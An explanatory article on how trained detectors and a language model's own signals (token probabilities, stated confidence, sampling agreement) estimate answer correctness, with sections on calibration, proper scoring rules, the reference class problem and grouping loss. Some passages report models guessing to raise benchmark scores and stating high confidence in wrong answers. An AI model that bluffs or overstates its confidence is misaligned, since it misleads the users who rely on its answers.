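# Using a trained detector's probabilities to judge when a language model is reliable

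## What is a reliability detector, and what other signs of confidence does a language model give?

A reliability detector is a small program that estimates whether an answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is correct. These models write about equally fluent prose whether the content is right or wrong, so people who rely on them want a number with each answer. To build a detector, a developer collects past answers from one model, marks each as right or wrong, and trains a classifier (a program that learns to sort new cases from marked examples) on them. For each new answer, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1. People often read an output of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the answer is correct, but whether that reading is justified depends on how the developer produced the number and where people use it.

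The model itself gives other signs of confidence, which need no marked examples: the probabilities it computed while writing, the confidence it states when asked, and how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. The lists inside the stack are the model's *hidden states*. After the last layer, a final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Many current models write a long passage of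 reasoning this way before answering.

Unless a developer adds a tool such as web search, nothing in this loop checks the text against the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give two reasons why errors survive. The first comes from the initial training, which fits the model to a huge body of text. The model rarely gets spelling and grammar wrong because they follow patterns that recur throughout that text, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear there once or never. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

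Their other reason is the way developers score models. Most popular tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different expansions, all specific and wrong, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

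### Four signals for one question

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a model whose internals anyone can download, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow. After reasoning about the question, the model answered York, wrote that it was "not 100% sure", and put its confidence at 85 out of 100.

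*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to the text it wrote, combined into one score. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the chance of the whole answer is the product of the chances of its tokens:

$$P_{\text{text}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability of token number $t$, given the question and the tokens already written. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, although the model assigned a high probability at every step. A common fix is to take the $T$-th root, which brings the score back to 0.9. The score still measures how probable the wording is, rather than how probable it is that the wording is true. A correct answer can have a dozen phrasings that divide the probability among them. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also points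 out that a wrong first token can make the tokens after it highly probable. If Qwen had continued "York, in the north of England", the extra words would have scored very well, because York is there.

*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model reports when asked, as a number or in words. The 85 is an example. Researchers word the request in many ways. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer, and the model must choose among ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), with no reasoning allowed. The reply is easy to read, but it is also easy to overrate because the model generates it token by token like any other text, and nothing in that process ties it to how often the model is right. Shorinwa and colleagues report that stated values mostly fall between 80% and 100%, often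 in multiples of five. They also give an example in which a model gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature recorded in Antarctica and stated that it was "100% confident".

*Sampling agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question several times. The runs can differ because the software usually draws tokens at random. If ten runs of the culture question gave York six times, Glasgow three times and Edinburgh once (invented figures), the agreement on York would be 0.6. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), attempts "will converge on that same answer" when the model can find the right one, while incorrect answers will be more random. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, which is in autumn, and got 3 July, 15 June and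 1 January.

Other errors, however, recur when the question is repeated. When the same model was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, so at least five of the ten trials produced the same wrong answer. Longer answers are also harder to compare, because two sentences can share no words and still mean the same thing. Researchers usually use a second model to judge whether each answer implies the other.

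The *detector* is the only one of the four that learns from graded answers. Each answer gets a *correctness label* of 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The label can come from a person, another model, comparison with a reference answer, or a test that runs a piece of code. Because the detector learns to predict these labels, any grading mistakes affect what it learns. Xi and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, grade the answers and then audited 700 of the grades by hand.

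Their detector is a *probe*, meaning a small detector that reads the language model's hidden states. It takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token before the answer begins, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for answers labelled 1 and low for answers labelled 0. Xi and colleagues fitted theirs on answers to 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For the wrong answer, York, it output 0.665, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.69. This is a less confident rating than the model's own 85, but still well above even odds.

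A detector does not need access to the model's internals. In the same paper, Xi and colleagues also fitted one to surface features: the length of the reasoning, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the token probability. That detector's output therefore already combines several of the model's own signals.

None of the four signs of confidence involves checking the answer against the facts. Xi and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders and selected the cases where it chose the same wrong answer every time. Every source of confidence they tried stayed high on those cases, between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe averaged 0.67.

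### What each signal needs

The signals differ a good deal in who can use them.

| Signal | Access | Extra cost per answer | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the written tokens | Almost none | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or one short extra request | None |
| Sampling agreement | Text only | Typically 10 to 20 times the computation | None |
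| Probe | Hidden states | One weighted sum | Often thousands, for each model |
| Detector on surface features | Text, and token probabilities if it uses them | Very little | Often thousands, for each model |

The figure for sampling comes from *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that grade other models' answers. In that study, ten samples worked best, and the probe needed about a tenth of the computation. That comparison leaves out the work of collecting labels, which a developer does once for all later answers. Sampling can also use less computation. Kalai and colleagues drew only two answers, asked the same model whether they were consistent, and withheld the answer if they were not. On four leading models, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers.

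Access to token probabilities is the harder limit, at least for people outside the companies. Programming interfaces for commercial models used to offer these probabilities routinely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* now tells developers to remove the request for them whenever the model's reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic says that its interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores the corresponding field. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer reports getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them. A single forum post is only weak evidence that Google is restricting access too.

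Hidden states are harder to access, because an interface that returns only text does not expose them. Only the companies that run the models and people who work with downloadable models can therefore use probes. Everyone else can use stated confidence, sampling agreement and detectors built from text.

### Calibration and discrimination

The *base rate* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right has a base rate of 0.7. The base rate depends on both the model and the set of questions. For example, Qwen3-14B got 73% right on the 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Xi and colleagues used for testing, but under 7% on a version of SimpleQA.

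A detector that outputs 0.7 for every one of the 1,000 answers would be perfectly *calibrated*, because calibration requires only that, among the answers given a probability $p$, a share $p$ is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration is a property of a population and does not reveal which individual answers are right. Someone with time to recheck 300 of the answers would have to choose them at random, and would find about 90 of the 300 errors.

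A detector also needs *discrimination*, which is how well its score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four invented detectors for the same 1,000 answers show how a detector can have one quality without the other.

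| Detector | Output | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 for all 1,000 answers | Yes | 0.5 |
| Two-level | 0.9 for 500 answers (450 right), 0.5 for the other 500 (250 right) | Yes | 0.74 |
| Inflated | 0.99 and 0.8 for the same two groups | No, both numbers are too high | 0.74 |
| Perfect ranker | 0.99 for the 700 right answers, 0.9 for the 300 wrong ones | No | 1 |

The two-level detector's probabilities are accurate, and they are also useful, since rechecking 300 answers from its lower group would turn up about 150 errors. The inflated detector ranks the answers identically, so it has the same AUROC, but its probabilities are wrong. A user who trusts its probability for the upper group expects 5 errors in 500 answers and gets 50. A language model's stated confidence can be inflated in the same way. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that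 a model gave a confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

With the perfect ranker, a cutoff at 0.95 would separate every right answer from every wrong one. But its outputs average 0.96 when only 70% of the answers are right, and a user who trusted anything above 0.85 would accept all 300 errors. Finding the right cutoff requires answers already labelled right or wrong. Work on detectors has often reported only the ranking, but Radharapu and colleagues stress that good ranking does not imply accurate probabilities, or vice versa.

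The York answer alone therefore refutes neither number. If the probe is calibrated, about a third of the answers that score 0.665 should be wrong, and York may be one of them. The same reasoning applies to the model's 85 if about 85% of the answers with that stated confidence are right. Testing either claim requires a large group of labelled answers, and the result applies only to answers like those in the group. When, then, can someone read a detector's output as the probability that a new answer is correct? And how does combining the probe's 0.665 with the model's 0.85 affect that interpretation?

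## How is a detector trained to output a probability?

Developers train a detector on answers already labeled for correctness. They adjust it to reduce a measure of error that is lowest, on average, when the output equals the share of answers that are correct. This is why people can read a number like the 0.665 for York as a probability. But real training only partly meets the conditions for this reasoning, and the probability is of whatever the labels record, which is not always correctness.

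### The training pipeline

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure, one typical of the field, for many kinds of probe. They took about 1,000 questions with known answers from each of seven public datasets. A language model answered each question once, picking the most probable token at every step. For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, a program compared the model's choice with the reference answer. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the free-text answers.

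They then extracted *features* from each answer, which are the numbers the classifier takes as input. In the simplest case, these are the few thousand numbers in the hidden state at the last token. They used 80% of the labelled answers for training and 20% for testing, and rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training answers.

The basic classifier is the same formula as in Xi and colleagues' probe, $p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$. For each labelled answer, the software computes $p$ and then the *log loss*:

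$$\ell(y, p) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 or 0, and the logarithm is natural. If York had been a training answer, with $y = 0$ and $p = 0.665$, its loss would have been $-\log 0.335 \approx 1.09$. The software moves the weights and the constant $b$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this formula, the step is proportional to $(y-p)h$ for the weights and to $y-p$ for $b$. The step is therefore large for a wrong answer with a high $p$ and very small for an answer whose $p$ is already close to its label. Srey and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes through the training answers. After training, the software scores a new answer just by extracting the same features and computing $p$.

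### Why log loss leads to a probability

Consider a large group of answers with exactly the same features, of which a share $\eta$ is correct. The detector has to give them all the same output $q$, because it has nothing to tell them apart by. The average log loss over the group, and its slope, are:

$$L(q) = -\eta \log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-\eta}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $\eta$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the loss is smallest at $q = \eta$ and nowhere else. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the output and the label, has its minimum at the same place:

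$$B(q) = \eta(1-q)^2 + (1-\eta)q^2 = (q-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only at $q = \eta$, so the average loss is lowest there. Measures with this property are called *proper scores*. Some measures that look reasonable are not proper. The table shows the average loss for a group in which 70% of the answers are correct.

| Output $q$ | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute error |
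|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.30 |

When 30% of a group of answers are wrong, their average absolute error, the distance between output and label, still keeps falling as the output approaches 1. A detector trained on absolute error would therefore give these answers a score near 1. Most probes use log loss instead, but Radharapu and colleagues trained theirs on the Brier score.

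Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, state that of all possible functions of the features, the one with the lowest expected log loss outputs the probability that the label is 1 given those features. Such a detector is calibrated, because the answers with an output of 0.7 come from groups with the same features in which 70% are correct. This holds even when the features are poor. With no features, the result is the constant detector, which always outputs the base rate. Better features improve discrimination by splitting the answers into groups with more extreme rates of correct answers.

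### Where training departs from the proof

The result of Liu and colleagues requires a detector that can represent any function and a loss averaged over the whole population of answers rather than a sample, but neither condition is met in practice.

A linear probe can't represent every function, so its probabilities can be wrong for some groups of answers. In an invented example, a detector has one feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the answers in these groups are right 50%, 50% and 95% of the time. The best fit of the form $\sigma(wx+b)$ outputs 0.41, 0.68 and 0.86, although only half of the answers that score 0.68 are right. The average output is still 0.65, which is the base rate. The two are always equal for a fully fitted probe of this kind, because training adjusts $b$ until the differences $y-p$ add up to zero.

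A detector trained on a limited number of answers can overfit them. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, each with its own weight in a linear probe, and Srey and colleagues had about 800 training answers per dataset. With more weights than answers, the probe can almost always separate the right training answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels were random. The log loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, which drives the outputs on the training answers towards 0 and 1. New answers get similarly extreme scores and are wrong more often than those scores imply. Developers reduce overfitting by penalising large weights, discarding features or stopping the training early.

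Early stopping can miss inflated probabilities if the developer monitors only AUROC. Srey and colleagues stopped training when AUROC on held-out answers had not improved for 20 passes. Doubling $w$ and $b$ turns outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.69 and 0.94 but leaves AUROC unchanged, so this rule cannot distinguish inflated probabilities from accurate ones.

One of their results hints that this mattered. Circular variance, a feature consisting of a single number, was almost useless, with an average AUROC of 0.52. A fully fitted probe on a useless feature would give every answer roughly the base rate and be well calibrated, but this probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 30 percentage points. ECE is the average gap between output and share correct when answers are grouped by output, here into ten groups. One possible explanation is that training stopped while $b$ was still far from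 its best value, since changing $b$ never affects AUROC. Srey and colleagues did not test this.

### Which probability the labels define

The proof works for any label that is 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues, for instance, marked a trivia answer correct if it scored at least 0.3 on Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, so strictly speaking their detector outputs the probability of passing that threshold. In the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) criticize papers for often leaving their criterion for "correct" implicit and then comparing results that use different criteria. They also distinguish correctness from two other targets, the model's own knowledge and faithfulness to a supplied text. For example, a summary that repeats a document's mistakes can be faithful to the document but incorrect.

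The differences are easiest to see on one question. In the previous section's invented runs of the culture question, the model answered York six times, Glasgow three times and Edinburgh once. Suppose the user sees one of the York answers.

| Training target | Value in this case | Meaning of the trained output |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is correct | 0 | Probability that the given answer is correct |
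| The model knows the answer, P(IK) | 0.3 | Probability that a fresh answer will be correct |
| Sampled answers disagree in meaning | Entropy of 0.90, then marked high or low | Probability that the disagreement is high |

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added an output layer to a language model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of sampled answers that would be correct. Log loss handles a fractional target such as 0.3 without any change, by the same derivation as above. Because the output is based only on the question, it is the same whichever answer the user sees. A user who saw one of the three Glasgow runs would have received a correct answer, but the target would still have been 0.3.

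The detector worked well on the kind of questions it was trained on. After training on trivia only, it could also predict, to a useful degree, which arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems the model would solve, but its probabilities on those problems were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the researchers placed a relevant source text before a trivia question, although the detector had been trained on questions without source texts.

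The word "know" slightly overstates what P(IK) measures, which is the model's success rate. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model can produce a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one. The paper therefore counts a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, dispensed with reference answers altogether. They sampled ten answers to each question, and a second model grouped those with the same meaning. From the share $s_k$ of answers in each group they computed the *semantic entropy*:

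$$H = -\sum_k s_k \log s_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, ten with different meanings give 2.30, and the culture question gives 0.90. The researchers chose the threshold that split the questions into a high and a low group with the values in each as close together as possible. They trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer, so the probe needs no further sampling when it is used.

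These probes generalised better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but did worse than the sampling methods, which needed about ten times as much computation. Their output is not a probability of error. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs, the entropy is 0, and an accurate probe will output a number near 0. An output of 0.1 therefore doesn't imply a 90% chance that the answer is correct. Converting the output into a probability of error requires labelled answers.

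Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, trained a probe on a target closer to correctness, without using correctness labels. They also sampled answers and grouped them by meaning, but then showed the groups to the same model as a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as an extra option. The probability the model assigned to an option became the training target. On Qwen2.5-32B, the probe matched the Brier score of a probe trained on correctness labels when tested on familiar data, and did substantially better on unfamiliar data. Because the target is still the model's own assessment, the probe should also be wrong where the model is confidently wrong.

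### From true statements to fine-tuned models

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell helped start the current line of work in 2023 with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Half of their test statements were true. Few real uses have that base rate, so good accuracy on the test does not establish what the detector's output means in other settings. Many researchers have since looked for richer features than a single hidden state. Some combined the hidden states from all layers or tracked how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Others used *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. For example, the lookback ratio compares the attention weight on the question with the weight on the answer so far.

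Liu and colleagues built a detector to predict whether a model's answers were correct, with three versions for different levels of access to the model. The white-box version uses the model's hidden states and 20 features based on token probabilities, such as the lowest and average probability in the answer. The grey-box version uses only the 20 features. The black-box version runs a second, downloadable model on the question and finished answer, and uses that model's hidden states and probabilities. The classifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.

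On trivia answers by Llama 2 7B, the best single score that needs no training reached an AUROC of 0.77. The grey-box detector reached 0.81 and the white-box detector 0.90. The black-box detector did best, at 0.93, possibly because it used Gemma 7B to process the answers, and Gemma 7B contains more factual knowledge than Llama 2 7B. With the newer Llama 3 8B, the white-box detector did best, at 0.87, followed by the grey-box detector at 0.86. The black-box detector reached 0.84, slightly below the best untrained score.

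The paper also reports better calibration for the trained detectors, but the figures are hard to rely on. For the black-box detector on Llama 2 7B's trivia answers, the paper gives a log loss of 0.338 and a Brier score of 0.334. The Brier score on yes/no outcomes can't exceed about 0.41 times the log loss, so the two figures can't come from the same outputs.

Later results support the black-box approach, which doesn't need access to the internals of the model being judged. Srey and colleagues had the smaller Qwen3-4B read factual claims written by Qwen3-8B. A combination of probes on Qwen3-4B had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the same combination on Qwen3-8B.

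In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself on graded answers by training a small set of weights added inside it. About a thousand examples were enough to beat the existing methods they compared. In their experiments, a classifier trained on the model's unchanged features did not perform well. Others have since fine-tuned models to express their confidence in words, including Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur in *Finetuning language models to emit linguistic expressions of uncertainty* (2025).

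### What makes a probe better

These papers differ in features, labels, prompts and classifiers, so it is hard to tell what caused any improvement. Srey and colleagues therefore varied one thing at a time. They compared 19 types of feature on seven datasets, using five downloadable models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the datasets have short free-text answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two have yes/no answers (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two are multiple-choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC).

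Simple features were hard to beat when detectors were trained and tested on the same dataset. In the table of selected results, the same-dataset figures are averages over all five models, while the transfer figures are for Qwen3-8B only. "Same format" means, for example, training on one short-answer dataset and testing on another.

| Feature | AUROC, same dataset | ECE, same dataset (points) | AUROC, new dataset, same format | AUROC, new format |
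|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged | 0.83 | 22.7 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.82 | 21.6 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 20.8 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 18.5 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 15.4 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Distance from typical correct answers | 0.65 | 62.4 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the layers' hidden states differ, and the average spread of the token probabilities. It ranked answers less well than the raw hidden states on familiar data, but it had the lowest calibration error. Its performance barely dropped when the question format changed, while the lookback ratio's fell nearly to chance. Srey and colleagues suspect that a probe trained on raw features learns patterns specific to one task along with the signs of error. The order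 of the features changed considerably on Gemma 3 12B, so the table is no guide to choosing a feature for another model.

Even the best ECE in the table, about 15 points, is poor. With a gap that large, answers given a 0.8 could easily be right only 65% of the time. Part of the gap is noise, since each test set had only about 200 answers, and even a perfectly calibrated detector would show an ECE of several points on so few. But the rest is large enough that nobody should read these raw outputs as probabilities. Calibration and ranking also did not always worsen together when the data changed.

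Small neural networks did better than linear probes on the weak features, but only slightly better on hidden states and attention, and they generally did worse on new datasets. The probes' AUROC rose quickly up to about 128 to 256 labelled answers and only modestly after that. AUROC measures ranking, so this result does not show that 256 labels are enough for accurate probabilities.

How well the probes worked depended on the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, Srey and colleagues asked the models for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, although the answers were no less accurate. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, but not as well as with the answer alone. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning made Gemma 3 12B more accurate and its errors easier to detect.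 The researchers recommend direct answers as the default, but they had switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes, so it is unclear whether the advice applies to current models, which often reason at length before answering.

The source of the labels also made a difference, and probes trained on Gemini's grades had the highest AUROC. A human checked 100 answers from each short-answer dataset and agreed with Gemini's grades on 94% to 98% of them. The human agreed with grades based on Rouge-1 on 85% of the TriviaQA answers and only 56% of the SciQ answers.

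In a last test, the researchers trained probes on all seven datasets together, some 7,000 labelled answers, and applied them to single claims from longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. On Qwen3-8B, the best of these probes reached an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probe on the last hidden state. A score computed from the model's raw outputs, without training, reached 0.68. The best trained and untrained methods were also within about a point of each other on Gemma and Llama, so training on thousands of labels from a different kind of question helped very little.

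### Labels when the model is almost always right

A detector also needs enough wrong answers to learn from. If a language model gets nearly every training question right, the detector minimizes log loss by outputting probabilities close to 1 throughout, and it learns little about what distinguishes errors. Harder questions produce more wrong answers, but they are expensive to create. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000 to build.

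Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to produce the errors artificially. They damaged a copy of a model, ran easy questions through it, and trained a linear probe to predict from the copy's hidden states whether its answers were correct. They then applied the probe to the original model, whose answers the damage did not affect. They damaged the copy either with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the calculation (here, in the attention layers), or with *unlearning*, which trains the copy to do worse on chosen questions. To set the amount of damage without any hard questions, they picked the version whose probe outputs varied most on easy ones.

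The training set had 1,000 easy questions, which the original models answered with over 90% accuracy. The tests used two hard collections, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with three models and probes that read the hidden state either before or after the answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations, dropout gave a better Brier score than an ordinary probe. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, with the probe reading after the answer, the Brier score improved from 0.423 to 0.219 and the ECE fell from 45.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the gain was in calibration, and AUROC fell in half of the combinations.

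Some of these improvements start from very poor scores. On GPQA, where the same model was right 24.7% of the time, dropout lowered the probe's Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227. A constant output of 0.247 would have scored better, at 0.186. Choosing that constant requires labelled hard questions, which the method is meant to do without, but the comparison shows how inaccurate the probe's probabilities still were.

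Dropout also worsened the ECE on easy questions in five of six combinations. On one easy set, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 98% of the questions correctly, but the ECE of the probe that read after the answer rose from 0.8 to 18.1 points. With so few wrong answers, a gap that large has to come mostly from outputs that are too low, averaging a little over 0.8. This fits the probe's training, which used labels for the damaged copy, because that copy makes more mistakes than the model the probe was meant to judge. Unlearning did less harm on easy questions in most combinations, but it takes much more computation and usually helped less on hard questions.

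## Whose uncertainty does the number describe?

On easy questions, the probabilities from Hager and colleagues' probe were probably too low because they described the answers of the damaged copy. A detector's output always refers to some class of answers in this way. An output of 0.8 amounts to the claim that, among answers from a certain population whose features produce this score, about 80% are correct:

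$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = 0.8) = 0.8$$

Here $S$ is the detector's output and $Y$ is the correctness label.

### One answer, many classes

Every answer belongs to many classes. The York answer is among the answers that the probe scored at 0.665, the answers with a stated confidence of 85, Qwen's answers about European cities, and the answers in which the model wrote that it was "not 100% sure". Each class has its own share of correct answers, and nothing in the data identifies one of these shares as the real probability that the York answer is correct.

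Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, explain it with the example of an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer can use the death rate among women of her age, or among those who also share her high blood pressure or her job. These rates differ, and a class that matches Alice in every respect contains only Alice. Doctors face the same problem in practice. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient.

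In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid assessed weather forecasters by their calibration, which compares forecasts with the actual weather rather than with a hidden "true" chance of rain on a given day. He doubted that anyone could find a set of days that were identical in all relevant respects, or that different forecasters would agree on the set.

Dawid's main result concerns a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Someone else picks a test set of days, such as every day with a forecast near 30% or every day after a rainy one, deciding whether to include each day before its weather is known. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, in the long run, the average forecast in this set will match the share of rainy days. Real forecasters often fail such tests,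 so under the theory they assign probability zero to something that does happen. Dawid regarded this as a serious problem for the theory when applied to people. He saw no such problem for a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program tuned on past patients, because people trust it only while it works and can correct or discard it. A detector is a system of this kind.

The rule for choosing a test set also applies to detectors. A critic can test a detector on chemistry questions or on long answers, but a collection of errors that the detector scored highly isn't evidence against its calibration if the critic picked them because they were errors.

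*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) examines what we can conclude about a single case from a calibrated probability. In one example, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who failed statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Similarly, the risk that a language model's answer is wrong could be the share of other questions the model got wrong, or the share of other models that got this question wrong.

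Dawid concludes that a probability is valid only relative to the information behind it. Suppose a calibrated detector gives a group of answers a probability of 0.8, and the user then learns how often the model is right about each subject. The answers now get different probabilities, which still average 0.8. If the user can check them all in an encyclopedia, each probability becomes 0 or 1. The 0.8 is still valid for someone who has only the detector. In Dawid's view, individual cases have no objective risk that the 0.8 could fail to match, and forecasts that have passed a good range of tests deserve "some limited confidence" in the single case. In betting terms, 0.8 is a sensible probability for a user who knows nothing that sets this answer apart from others with the same score. It stops being sensible once the user knows, say, that the question is about an obscure person and that the detector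 does badly on such questions.

Two forecasts that disagree can also be tested against each other. Roth and colleagues prove that if two models give substantially different probabilities for many cases, those cases include a large group for which their average predictions also differ. Labelling that group will show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it. If a probe and a model's stated confidence differed across thousands of answers as they do on York, labelling answers from such a group would help correct at least one of them. Repeating this procedure guarantees that the two models end up agreeing almost everywhere, but they can agree well before their probabilities are correct.

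### When one score covers two groups

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.8. Half of them are about well-known people, and 95% of those are right. The other half are about little-known people, and 65% of those are right. In total, 475 + 325 = 800 answers are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated across the full set, but it is 15 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second. A user who asks only about little-known people will find 35% of the answers wrong instead of the expected 20%.

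*Grouping loss* measures this kind of error. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known decomposition of proper scores, which for the Brier score of a single output comes to:

$$\underbrace{E[(S-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

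$C$ is the share of correct answers among those with the same score, and $Q$ is the share among those with the same features. In the example, $C$ is 0.8 and $Q$ is 0.95 or 0.65. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and the irreducible loss is 0.1375. These add up to the Brier score of 0.16. A calibration test measures only the calibration loss. The Brier score includes all three losses but doesn't separate them, so a score of 0.16 could also come from a detector that makes the best possible use of its features.

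The size of the grouping loss depends on which features define $Q$. A detector is trained to estimate the probability of a correct answer given its features. If its estimates were exact, it would have no grouping loss with respect to those features, but it could still have a large one with respect to information they leave out.

Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the cases with similar scores into regions with similar features and compare the share of positive cases in each region. Differences between regions reveal some grouping loss, but the estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. The method also corrects for the effect of binning the scores. Cases with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 may land in the same bin, and the difference between them would otherwise count as grouping loss.

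Language models show this effect. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by how well it agreed with other sampled answers. Overall, the scores were close to the actual shares of correct answers. They were also satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The scores were better calibrated for well-known people than for obscure ones.

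The estimated grouping loss for Mistral's birth-date scores was only about 0.002. This estimate is a lower bound and an average over all the people, so it is weak evidence that the scores are reliable for any particular group of users.

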